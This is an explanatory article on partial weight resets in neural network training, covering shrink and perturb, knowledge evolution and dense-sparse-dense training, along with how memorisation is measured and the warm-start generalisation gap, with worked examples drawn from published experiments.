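# Partial weight resets during neural network training: shrink and perturb, other reset schemes, and their effect on memorisation and generalisation

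## What is a partial reset, and what does it mean for a network to memorise?

A partial weight reset replaces some of a neural network's weights with fresh random values partway through training, or blends all of them with fresh random values. Training then continues on the same data. Several research groups have reported that networks trained this way do better on data outside the training set. The usual explanation is that a reset removes what the network has memorised about individual training examples and leaves the general patterns in place. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training set-up, and researchers still dispute the explanation, partly because they use "memorise" in several senses.

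### How training works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into a score for each possible label. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, and they start out random. Training processes a small batch of labelled examples at a time and condenses the network's errors into one number, the loss. In classification the loss on an example is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves every weight the opposite way:

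w ← w − α∇L(w)

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.795. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps. Runs of 100 or 200 epochs are common.

Training repeats the same examples many times, so a network can reach 100% accuracy on them without finding the rule that produced the labels. *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers, 2021) demonstrates this with a toy task. Each example is a list of 128 numbers. The first three, each −1 or 1, encode in binary which of eight classes it belongs to, and the other 125 are random noise. After 1,800 steps on 256 examples, a small network classified all of them correctly but only about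 51% of new ones. With so few examples and so many irrelevant numbers, some combinations of noise match the labels by chance, and the network had fitted these along with the real signal. The difference between the two accuracies, here about 49 percentage points, is the generalisation gap. Adding resets during the same 1,800 steps raised accuracy on new examples to between 53% and 73%, depending on which of five schemes was used, and training accuracy stayed at 100%.

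In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A plain network with three hidden layers and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On the test images, the plain network scored 52% and the convolutional network 86%, so training accuracy alone did not show which network would do better on new images.

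### The reset update

Most reset schemes fit one formula, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote as

w ← (1 − s) ⊙ w + s ⊙ η

where w is the list of all the weights, η is a list of fresh random values of the same length, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The mask s holds a 1 for each weight to reset and a 0 for each weight to keep. With six weights and a mask that picks out the second and the fifth, the update works like this:

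| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value w | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mask s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh value η | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| New value | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The first weight becomes (1 − 0) × 0.80 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.80, and the second becomes (1 − 1) × (−1.20) + 1 × (−0.10) = −0.10. Some papers flip the convention and write 1 for the weights they keep. The named schemes differ mainly in how they choose the mask. Shrink and perturb has no mask, and instead scales every weight down and adds a little noise. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) cover both kinds in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* by defining a reset as any function that computes new weights from the current ones and a fresh random set.

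Rewinding and returning to a checkpoint are easy to confuse with a reset. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) uses "rewinding" to mean putting weights back to the values they had before the first training step. In the table above, weights 2 and 5 would return to their original random values instead of receiving new ones. Returning to a checkpoint restores values saved during training, say at epoch 60, so the network keeps whatever it had learned by then, including memorised details. But *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), a study of networks from which some weights have been deleted, uses "weight rewinding" to mean going back any chosen number of epochs, which is closer to returning to a checkpoint. The method in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) is a hybrid that periodically sets a network's weights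 to a running average of their past values, with no new randomness.

### Stages, budgets and the drop after each reset

Resets divide training into stages. Zaidi and colleagues fix a total budget of N epochs, split it into T stages of N/T epochs each, and apply a reset between stages. A budget of 200 epochs in ten stages gives nine resets and 20 epochs per stage. The fixed total matters because extra training can itself change test accuracy, and adding ten stages to an ordinary run multiplies the number of gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues found this problem with knowledge evolution, an earlier scheme that repeatedly resets the same random subset of weights. The original paper reported better generalisation, but when Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary network for as many epochs as all the stages combined, it outperformed knowledge evolution.

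Accuracy drops abruptly at each reset, because the surviving weights had adapted to values that are no longer there, and then it recovers. Zaidi and colleagues plotted runs on CIFAR images with ten stages of shrink and perturb and no other safeguards against overfitting. Accuracy recovered quickly after each reset, and each stage ended with higher test accuracy than the one before. Ordinary training levelled off early, and the network with resets had overtaken it by epoch 50. Replacing every weight caused deeper drops and slower recoveries, which under a fixed training budget leaves too few steps per stage to make up the loss.

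Zhou and colleagues count an operation as forgetting only if training accuracy drops but stays above the level of an untrained network, so that some information survives. Knowledge evolution largely failed this test because, after its first stage, training accuracy stayed near 100% through the resets, which left little to relearn.

### Three ways to measure memorisation

One direct test of memorisation is to train a network on labels it can fit only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with one of the ten classes drawn at random, which removes any connection between image and label. A convolutional network trained with the same settings as on the true labels still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted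 95% of the random labels.

Networks that fit random labels do not converge on a shared rule. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. All 20 agreed on the training images, but their confident predictions on unseen images contradicted one another. Memorising also takes longer than learning true labels. In their fitted curves, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy levels off at about 10 for true labels and about 35 for random ones as the training set grows. A reset that returns a network to an earlier phase of learning could therefore plausibly erase more of what it learns slowly than of what it learns quickly.

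Experiments with random labels show that a network can memorise, but not whether it does so when the labels are correct. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this during normal training by attaching a small extra output layer to an image network. They trained only that layer to predict a random label assigned to each image, while the rest of the network learned the true labels as usual. By the end of training on ImageNet, the extra layer got about 70% of its random labels right. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so ordinary training had built up enough detail about individual images to tell most of them apart.

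For a verdict on a single example, the standard definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* It compares networks trained with the example and networks trained without it:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i, trained with it) − P(correct on example i, trained without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that 95% of networks label an odd photograph of a bee correctly when it is in their training set, and 20% do when it is not. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and the photograph counts as memorised. A typical photograph of a bee, which 99% of networks label correctly with it in the training set and 97% without it, scores 0.02.

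Computing this directly for a data set of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes, using a random 70% of the images for each network. Each image was left out for about 1,200 of the networks, so the same runs gave scores for all the images. On ImageNet, with 2,000 networks, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. The images with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures.

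Averaged over the training set, the first term of Feldman's score is training accuracy, and the second is accuracy on examples absent from training, or test accuracy. The average score therefore equals the expected generalisation gap. If two methods both fit the training data perfectly and one does five percentage points better on the test, its average score is 0.05 lower. Under this definition, "resets reduce memorisation" and "resets narrow the generalisation gap" are the same claim, so one cannot explain the other. To show that resets narrow the gap by reducing memorisation, researchers need a measure of memorisation that does not depend on the gap, such as how many deliberately wrong labels a network has fitted.

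Becker and colleagues make the related objection that two near-identical photographs of the same unusual object can both be memorised and still score low, because when one is removed the network can learn the label from the other. On CIFAR-100, they found a correlation of only 0.08 between Feldman's score and their own across individual images. Their measure is also limited, because the extra layer can succeed on any image that the network represents distinctively, whether or not the network needed to memorise its label.

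Since the direct measures take a lot of computation, many experiments use proxies that need less. One is the output margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores, so a network that gives "bee" 3.2 and "wasp" 3.0 has a margin of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues treated the 10% of each batch with the smallest margins as difficult examples, likely to be memorised. Another proxy is the training step after which the network's prediction for an example stops changing. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found that examples learned late also tend to be those whose prediction settles only in the network's last layers. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020), proxies based on learning speed reach a rank correlation of about 0.9 with accuracy on held-out examples. *What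 is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) compared one such proxy with Feldman's score and called the correlation moderate. All of these proxies measure difficulty rather than memorisation itself, since a network can learn a hard example through a pattern that it shares with others.

### Why some memorisation is useful

Feldman argued that much memorisation is necessary for high accuracy. He treated each class as a mixture of many kinds, a few common and many rare. The label "bird", for example, covers hundreds of species seen from different angles and in different light. In a training set of n examples, some kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up roughly 1/n of all data, it will appear again in a large test set, and memorising its one training example improves accuracy on it. If the example is a one-off outlier, memorising it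 gains nothing. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise both.

An algorithm that does not memorise can make many more errors. In Feldman's model, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind in the sample, and an algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible one. This argument for memorising does not apply to wrong labels on common kinds, because the other examples already show the right answer and memorising the wrong one can only hurt accuracy.

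Feldman and Zhang tested the idea by finding training images that had high memorisation scores and also made a marked difference to accuracy on at least one test image. CIFAR-100 had at most 1,015 of these among its 50,000 training images. Training without them lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of that loss is an artefact, because some CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set, and memorising one image of a pair helps the network classify the other. Nearly all the strongest influences came from such pairs, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these were between similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

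Becker and colleagues penalised a network whenever their extra layer succeeded. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, and it also helped when they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, partly because of the duplicates. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately scarce classes, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. They interpret these results to mean that memorisation helps where data are scarce and hurts where they are plentiful or mislabelled.

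Memorisation can also hurt when a network relies mainly on a coincidence in the training data, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Suppose nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass. A network can use the grass to recognise them and memorise the few cows on sand. The loss is then close to zero, so training no longer pushes the network to learn what a cow looks like.

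A reset that permanently erased everything the network had memorised would therefore lose useful information. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that training resumes on the same data, so the network can memorise the rare examples again.

### The standard regularisers

Resets compete with older methods for improving accuracy on new data, known as regularisers, and most modern training runs already use several.

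Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. In Becker and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, strong enough weight decay reduced the share of wrong labels that the network fitted to nearly zero.

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, such as by cropping them or changing their brightness, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same input twice. Random crops raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 85.8% to 89.3%, while weight decay alone added only 0.3 points.

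A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the steps during training, usually from large to small. Cosine annealing lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, and Zaidi and colleagues restarted the curve at every stage. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever accuracy on held-out data had not improved for 20 epochs.

Early stopping holds out part of the training data (10% in Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments) and ends training when accuracy on that part stops improving. This can happen before the network has fitted its hardest examples, but Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10.

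None of these methods fully explains why networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient", because their networks did reasonably well without any of it and several could still fit random labels with weight decay.

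## Why was shrink and perturb invented, and how does it work?

Models in everyday use often need regular updates because new data keep arriving. A social media site that filters uploaded images with a neural network may receive millions of new images a day, while most of its training data stay the same. Continuing from yesterday's weights, known as a warm start, seems likely to take less computation than training again from random ones. This works well for simple models such as logistic regression. Their loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, so training reaches the same minimum from any starting point, and gets there sooner from a nearby one. But Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that neural networks with a warm start do worse on unseen data than networks trained from scratch. They invented shrink and perturb to close that gap while keeping much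 of the time saved.

### The warm-start problem

The basic experiment trained two copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. One trained on a random half of the training images until it had fitted them, then on all the images from the weights it had reached. The other trained on all the images from random weights. The experiment covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the plain gradient step on small batches, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images.

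| Data and optimiser | Half the data only | All the data, warm start | All the data, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 10.6 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN, SGD | 85.9 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| SVHN, Adam | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-10 with Adam, adding the second half of the data raised test accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for a network trained from scratch but only 3.9 for the warm-started one. Both networks had fitted the training images, so the difference did not show in training accuracy. On SVHN with Adam, the gap almost vanished, but a small fully connected network was 7.3 points less accurate when warm-started than when trained from scratch. For logistic regression, the loss was never more than 0.9 points. The gap was larger when the first portion of the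 data was smaller.

Other researchers had shown that a network trained first on blurred images and then on sharp ones performs worse than one trained on sharp images from the start. Here both portions were random samples of the same collection, so a change in the kind of data cannot explain the worse performance.

To imitate a stream of data, Ash and Adams gave a ResNet-18 the CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time. After each addition, they trained two versions of the network to convergence on all the images so far. One started from random weights, and the other, warm-started version began with its weights from the previous round. The warm-started version needed far less training time, but its accuracy was lower, and the accuracy gap widened as the images accumulated. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative showed the same pattern.

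### Ordinary remedies that failed

Ash and Adams tested whether different training settings would fix the problem. They tried every combination of four batch sizes (16 to 128) and three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1), and let the settings differ between the two rounds. Some warm-started networks matched networks trained from scratch, but their second round alone took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also had little correlation with their weights at the start of that round, so the networks had apparently forgotten most of what they learned in the first round.

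Stopping the first round early did not help either. They saved the weights every five epochs while training on half the data, then started the second round from each saved copy. A few epochs on half the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

Next they applied regularisation in both rounds, using an L2 penalty on large weights (closely related to weight decay), a penalty on confident predictions, or adversarial training. At every strength they tried, a network trained from scratch with the same regularisation did better than the warm-started one, by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points. The strongest L2 penalty gave both networks their best accuracy, 72.7% from scratch and 63.9% after a warm start, but also the widest gap. Results at that strength varied a lot from run to run.

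Adding the largest amount of random noise to the old weights raised accuracy from 50.8% to 54.4%, but training took 165 minutes. Training from a random start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes.

### The update

Shrink and perturb changes the weights once, when new data arrive and before training resumes:

θ ← λθ + p

Here θ is a weight at the end of the previous round, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. When λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.80 with noise of 0.01 becomes 0.49, and a weight of −1.20 with noise of −0.02 becomes −0.74. Shrinking multiplies every weight by the same factor, so large weights remain large compared with small ones.

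In practice, Ash and Adams made the noise by scaling down the weights of a freshly initialised network, because standard initialisation gives different layers random values of different sizes. Zaidi and colleagues write this version as λθ + γθ_init, where θ_init is the fresh network, and use λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. Setting λ = 1 and γ = 0 gives a plain warm start, while λ = 0 and γ = 1 gives a fresh random network.

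Several later papers use a simplified form with a single setting:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

In this form, unlike in the original, a larger λ means a stronger reset, and λ = 0.8 multiplies the trained weights by 0.2. θ₀ is the network's weights before the first training step, so this version moves the weights partway back to their starting values and adds no new randomness.

### Why shrinking keeps the predictions

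Shrinking every weight by 40% leaves every predicted class unchanged in a ReLU network without biases or batch normalisation. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Biases are constants that a layer adds to its sums, and batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Without them, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W and applies ReLU, except the last layer, which skips the ReLU and outputs the class scores, or logits.

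The proof takes four steps.

1. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). If z is positive, both sides equal λz, and if z is negative, both sides equal zero.
2. After shrinking, the first layer computes ReLU(λW₁x) for an input x. By step 1 this is λ·ReLU(W₁x), so the first layer's output is λ times what it was.
3. The second layer receives an input that is λ times its old value and multiplies it by weights that are also λ times their old values, so its output is λ² times what it was. Each further layer adds another factor of λ, and after L layers the logits are λᴸ times their old values.
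4. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

The prediction's confidence does change. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose a three-layer network with two classes outputs logits of 8 for an image's correct class and 2 for the other. With λ = 0.5, the logits shrink by a factor of 0.5³ = 0.125.

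| | Before shrinking | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (8, 2) | (1, 0.25) |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.998 | 0.679 |
| Loss | 0.0025 | 0.387 |
| Gradient at the correct logit | −0.0025 | −0.321 |

The gradient at the correct logit is the predicted probability minus 1. Before shrinking, it was almost zero, so the image had almost no further influence on training. After shrinking, it is about 130 times larger. The gradient at an individual weight grows by a smaller factor, 130 × 0.25 or about 32, because it also passes through the other two layers, each of which now carries half as much signal. The network still classifies the image correctly but has to learn it again to become confident.

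Most real networks have biases, and for them the result is only approximate. In the third layer, for example, shrinking multiplies the bias by λ but the signal it is added to by λ³, so biases in later layers become too large relative to the signal. Ash and Adams shrank a fully connected network with biases and found that accuracy fell only when λ was below 0.6. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result becomes exact again if the biases shrink by the accumulated factor, which for three layers and λ = 0.5 means 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On CIFAR-10, networks rescaled this way kept their test accuracy at every scale tested, while ordinary scaling lowered it more the further the weights shrank. After 50 more epochs of training, both kinds of rescaled network beat the original's best accuracy.

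A batch normalisation layer cancels any change in the scale of the weights before it, so only the last normalisation layer and whatever follows it can change the size of the logits. The logits of a ResNet therefore shrink by much less than λᴸ. Ash and Adams found that only extreme shrinking hurt a ResNet's accuracy.

### Balancing the gradients of old and new data

After a warm start, the old images produce small gradients because the network already fits them, while the new images produce large ones. Ash and Adams measured this in the second round of the experiment with two halves of CIFAR-10, where the warm-started ResNet's average gradient was far larger for the new half than for the old half. After shrink and perturb, the two averages were similar, and the network still fitted the training data much faster than one starting from random weights.

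In the two-class example, the same network might get a new image badly wrong, with a logit of 2 for the correct class and 8 for the other. Before shrinking, the new image's gradient at the logits is about 400 times as large as the old image's. Shrinking reduces the new image's logits to 0.25 and 1, and its gradient is then only about twice as large as the old image's. Training now responds to both images instead of almost entirely to the new one.

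Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the solutions that explain the full data most naturally, and that balancing the gradients may make them reachable again. They report that settings that balanced the gradients better also closed more of the gap, but shrinking changes other things too, so this correlation doesn't establish that the balancing was the cause.

Ash and Adams found that raising the loss on old data is not enough. Shrinking only the last layer also lowers the logits and makes the network less confident, so the old images regain some gradient. But in their online experiment with 1,000 images a round, networks shrunk this way did no better than plain warm starts. Penalising confident predictions had failed too, so they concluded that the whole network needs to change before it trains on new data.

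*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* reports a similar result for resetting the final fully connected layers to their initial values. The reset helped only in VGG-16, an older convolutional network in which those layers hold 18% of the weights, a larger share than in the other networks tested.

Shrinking the earlier layers may matter because it makes each training step larger relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this in terms of the effective learning rate. When normalisation makes a network's output independent of the scale of its weights, plain gradient descent with learning rate α behaves as if the learning rate were α divided by the squared size of the weights. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the effective learning rate. With Adam it only doubles, because the size of Adam's steps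 does not depend on the scale of the gradient. This account fits the ResNet, where the proof about λᴸ does not apply. It also fits the finding that shrinking only the last layer fails, since that leaves the effective learning rate of the other layers unchanged.

### How much to shrink

The choice of λ trades training time against accuracy. In the online experiment, Ash and Adams fixed the noise factor at 0.01 and varied λ. With λ = 0.6, the ResNet matched the accuracy of training from scratch in every round and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch and were still faster, although training time rose as λ fell because the network started further from fitting the data.

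Adding some noise after shrinking the weights often improved accuracy and shortened training. When λ was very small and there was very little noise, the weights were so close to zero that the network could not learn reliably. Noise also matters when a larger language model is started from a smaller trained one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports a substantially worse loss without it.

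Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, timed the reset itself at 0.002 seconds for VGG-16. Nearly all the added compute goes into the training the network needs afterwards to recover.

Ash and Adams also tested the method when the second data set differs from the first, as in pre-training, where a network learns from a large collection before moving to a smaller one. They trained a ResNet-18 on one set of images and then on varying fractions of another. When the second set was small, a warm start often beat random weights. With more data, there was frequently a point beyond which training from scratch was better, and for very different data sets it was sometimes better throughout. This point is hard to predict, but shrink and perturb with λ = 0.3 and a noise factor of 0.0001 made predicting it unnecessary, because it did at least as well as the better of warm starting and training from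 scratch.

### How it differs from weight decay

Weight decay also multiplies weights by a factor below one, and applying shrink and perturb after every gradient step would amount to weight decay with added noise. In practice, weight decay is much more gradual. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, a common combination, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99995. Weight decay alone would need about 10,000 steps, or 26 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, to shrink a weight to 60% of its size, and gradient updates would counteract the shrinkage throughout. Shrink and perturb makes the whole change at once, when the new data arrive, and training can then enlarge the weights again.

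Ash and Adams found that L2 penalties did not close the warm-start gap. When they combined an L2 penalty with shrink and perturb, shrink and perturb still reduced the gap. The penalty in the online experiment was 0.001, which was about as strong as was practical, since one ten times larger stopped the network from fitting the training data reliably. Repeated use of shrink and perturb on a fixed data set gave only a marginal improvement, so in their experiments it was mainly useful when the data set was growing.

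### Does the gap survive full regularisation?

Almost all of these experiments used a fixed learning rate, and none used data augmentation. The best ResNet in the first table reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while similar networks trained with standard recipes reach well above 90%. A warm start might therefore hurt only poorly regularised networks.

Zaidi and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the data arriving in five portions, and compared training from scratch at each arrival, a warm start, and shrink and perturb. Without regularisation, they reproduced the original finding that the warm start did clearly worst and shrink and perturb did best. With data augmentation, weight decay and cosine annealing, all three reached about the same accuracy. A fully regularised ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet and then on all of it also showed no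 gap. They called the ImageNet work preliminary and left the general question for future research.

A likely reason is that strong regularisation removes the influence of a network's starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, multiplied the random starting weights of a small ResNet by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the rate in the original warm-start experiments, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed this spread. With a standard recipe of learning rate 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay and augmentation, the spread fell to zero and accuracy reached 94.2%.

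This evidence is indirect, because Das and colleagues varied the size of random weights and did not test warm starts. Adam also reduced the effect of weight size much more than it reduced the warm-start gap. In their experiments, it cut the spread between starting sizes from 26.5 points to 4.3, but in the original CIFAR-10 experiment the warm-start gap was nearly as large with Adam (3.6 points) as with SGD (4.5 points).

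Harder tests have still found a gap between warm-started and fresh networks. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* describes networks trained first on 10% of the data, with half the labels wrong, and then on the full, correctly labelled set. The tests covered four pairings of network and data set, from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. An L2 penalty and data augmentation both helped. Augmentation brought the warm-started networks to about the level of fresh networks trained without it, but fresh networks trained with it did better still. Shrink and perturb was the most effective single remedy, and combining it with both regularisers narrowed the gap further. The gap grew as the first data set became smaller or noisier, which may explain part of the disagreement with Zaidi and colleagues, who used correct labels and larger first portions.

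In the same tests, four other remedies designed to keep a network able to fit new training data made training loss fall faster but did not improve test accuracy. The warm-started networks already reached near-perfect training accuracy but generalised poorly, so resets that only revive inactive parts of a network did not address their problem.

The benefit of shrink and perturb also depends on network size. Oh and colleagues trained several networks on half the data for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. In most of their smaller networks, an L2 penalty made the warm-started version outperform a network trained from scratch, and shrink and perturb added little. This comparison favours the warm start, because the network trained from scratch had no regularisation. In VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the L2 penalty did not help, while shrink and perturb recovered much of the lost performance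 and sometimes beat training from scratch.

Han and colleagues began with 10% of the data and tested ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Their own reset method, FIRE, beat continued training on all three. Shrink and perturb was competitive with FIRE on the transformer but weaker on the two convolutional networks. They then added the data in ten equal steps. Complete resets caused accuracy to drop sharply at each step. Shrink and perturb avoided these drops but still finished below FIRE on the convolutional networks.

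Lyle and colleagues closed the gap without shrink and perturb. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. Throughout training they rescaled the weights to their original size, which stopped weight growth from lowering the effective learning rate, and they raised the learning rate again for the second round. Final accuracy was then the same whatever the size of the first portion. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights left a gap. With some layer-wise learning rate schemes, they had to raise the rate above its first-round value to close the gap completely.

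These four newer sets of experiments all used Adam or its close relative AdamW. Zaidi and colleagues used SGD with momentum and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method, so none of the four directly repeats their fully regularised test. Together, the newer experiments suggest that a good training recipe can remove the gap when the first data set is large and clean, but that the gap often persists when that data set is small or mislabelled. A fully regularised warm start may also save little time. In the original search over batch sizes and learning rates, the settings that closed the gap took as long as training from scratch.

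In all of these comparisons, the network keeps training on the old data. According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), an image-classification study by Shen and colleagues (2024) found a negligible gap after ten stages when training included all the earlier data, and a gap of about 17 points when it included none. Without the earlier data, the network also forgets the old images, and shrinking its weights cannot reverse this.

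Choosing a warm-start method for updating a model may require a trial run. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) describes networks that repeatedly retrain as simulations of particle detectors add data. The best of the warm-start methods it compares varied by task, and it recommends comparing them on a few designs before starting a full run.

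## Which weights should be reset, and how often?

Unlike shrink and perturb, the schemes in this table reset only some of the weights, so each needs a rule for choosing them.

| Scheme | Weights it resets | Typical share of the network | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-sparse-dense | The smallest in each layer | 25–50% | Zero |
| Knowledge evolution | A random subset, normally the same one every time | 20–36% | Random |
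| RIFLE | The final layer | Under 2% of a ResNet-50 | Random |
| Layerwise reinitialisation | All layers above a boundary that moves upward | Large at first, then smaller | Random |
| Later-layer forgetting | All layers above a fixed boundary | 75% in one ResNet-18 experiment | Random |

### The smallest weights

Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, proposed dense-sparse-dense training, which has three phases:

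1. Train the whole network as usual until the loss stops falling.
2. In each layer, set the smallest weights to zero (30% of them in the image experiments) and hold them there while the other weights go on training.
3. Release the zeroed weights and train the whole network again at a tenth of the original learning rate.

Small weights were chosen because removing them should raise the loss least. Near a minimum the gradient is almost zero, so removing a weight w changes the loss by roughly ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. If two weights have the same curvature, removing one of size 0.2 raises the loss about four times as much as removing one of size 0.1.

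The ImageNet tests started from published networks. For comparison, Han and colleagues also kept training the same networks at a lower learning rate for about as many extra epochs, without removing any weights. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong.

| Network | Starting point | Longer plain training | Dense-sparse-dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.14 | 30.20 | 30.02 |
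| VGG-16 | 31.50 | 29.33 | 27.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43 | 30.04 | 29.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01 | 23.58 | 22.89 |

Longer training alone gave 0.94 points of the 1.12-point improvement on GoogLeNet, half of the improvement on VGG-16, and 30–40% on the two ResNets.

Some of the remaining gain may come from the second phase rather than the reset. VGG-16's error had already dropped to 28.19% while the small weights were still at zero. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raise the same doubt. For their own comparisons, they turned the method into a repeated reset that selects the smallest 20% of weights at every stage.

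### A random subset

Taha, Shrivastava and Davis (2021), in *Knowledge Evolution in Neural Networks*, use a random mask drawn before training to reset the same weights at every stage. The other weights carry over and continue to train. Each stage, called a generation, lasts 200 epochs and repeats the full learning-rate schedule.

The simpler kind of mask picks individual weights, for example 30% of each layer. The other kind picks whole kernels, the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer that link one input channel to one output channel. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 kernels. If the mask keeps those that link the first 80 inputs to the first 80 outputs, 64% of the kernels are kept and the other 36% are reset. The kept kernels form a smaller network that can run on its own.

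The smaller network becomes much more accurate over the generations. Taha and colleagues trained a VGG-11 on CUB-200, a set of about 6,000 training photographs of 200 bird species, and kept the kernels connecting half of the inputs to half of the outputs. After the first generation, the kept part scored 0.5% when run alone, no better than guessing. After ten generations it scored 68.8%, against 69.7% for the full network, and needed 75% fewer arithmetic operations. This small gap in accuracy probably explains why, as Zhou and colleagues found, later resets in knowledge evolution barely lower training accuracy.

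Taha and colleagues also tried drawing a new mask for each generation instead of keeping one fixed. The fixed mask did far better when masks kept only 20% or 30% of the weights, but the two methods did about equally well at 50% or 80%. This is because a weight survives two successive redrawn masks only if both keep it. With 20% kept, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the network loses almost everything it has learned within two resets. With 80% kept, the probability is 64%.

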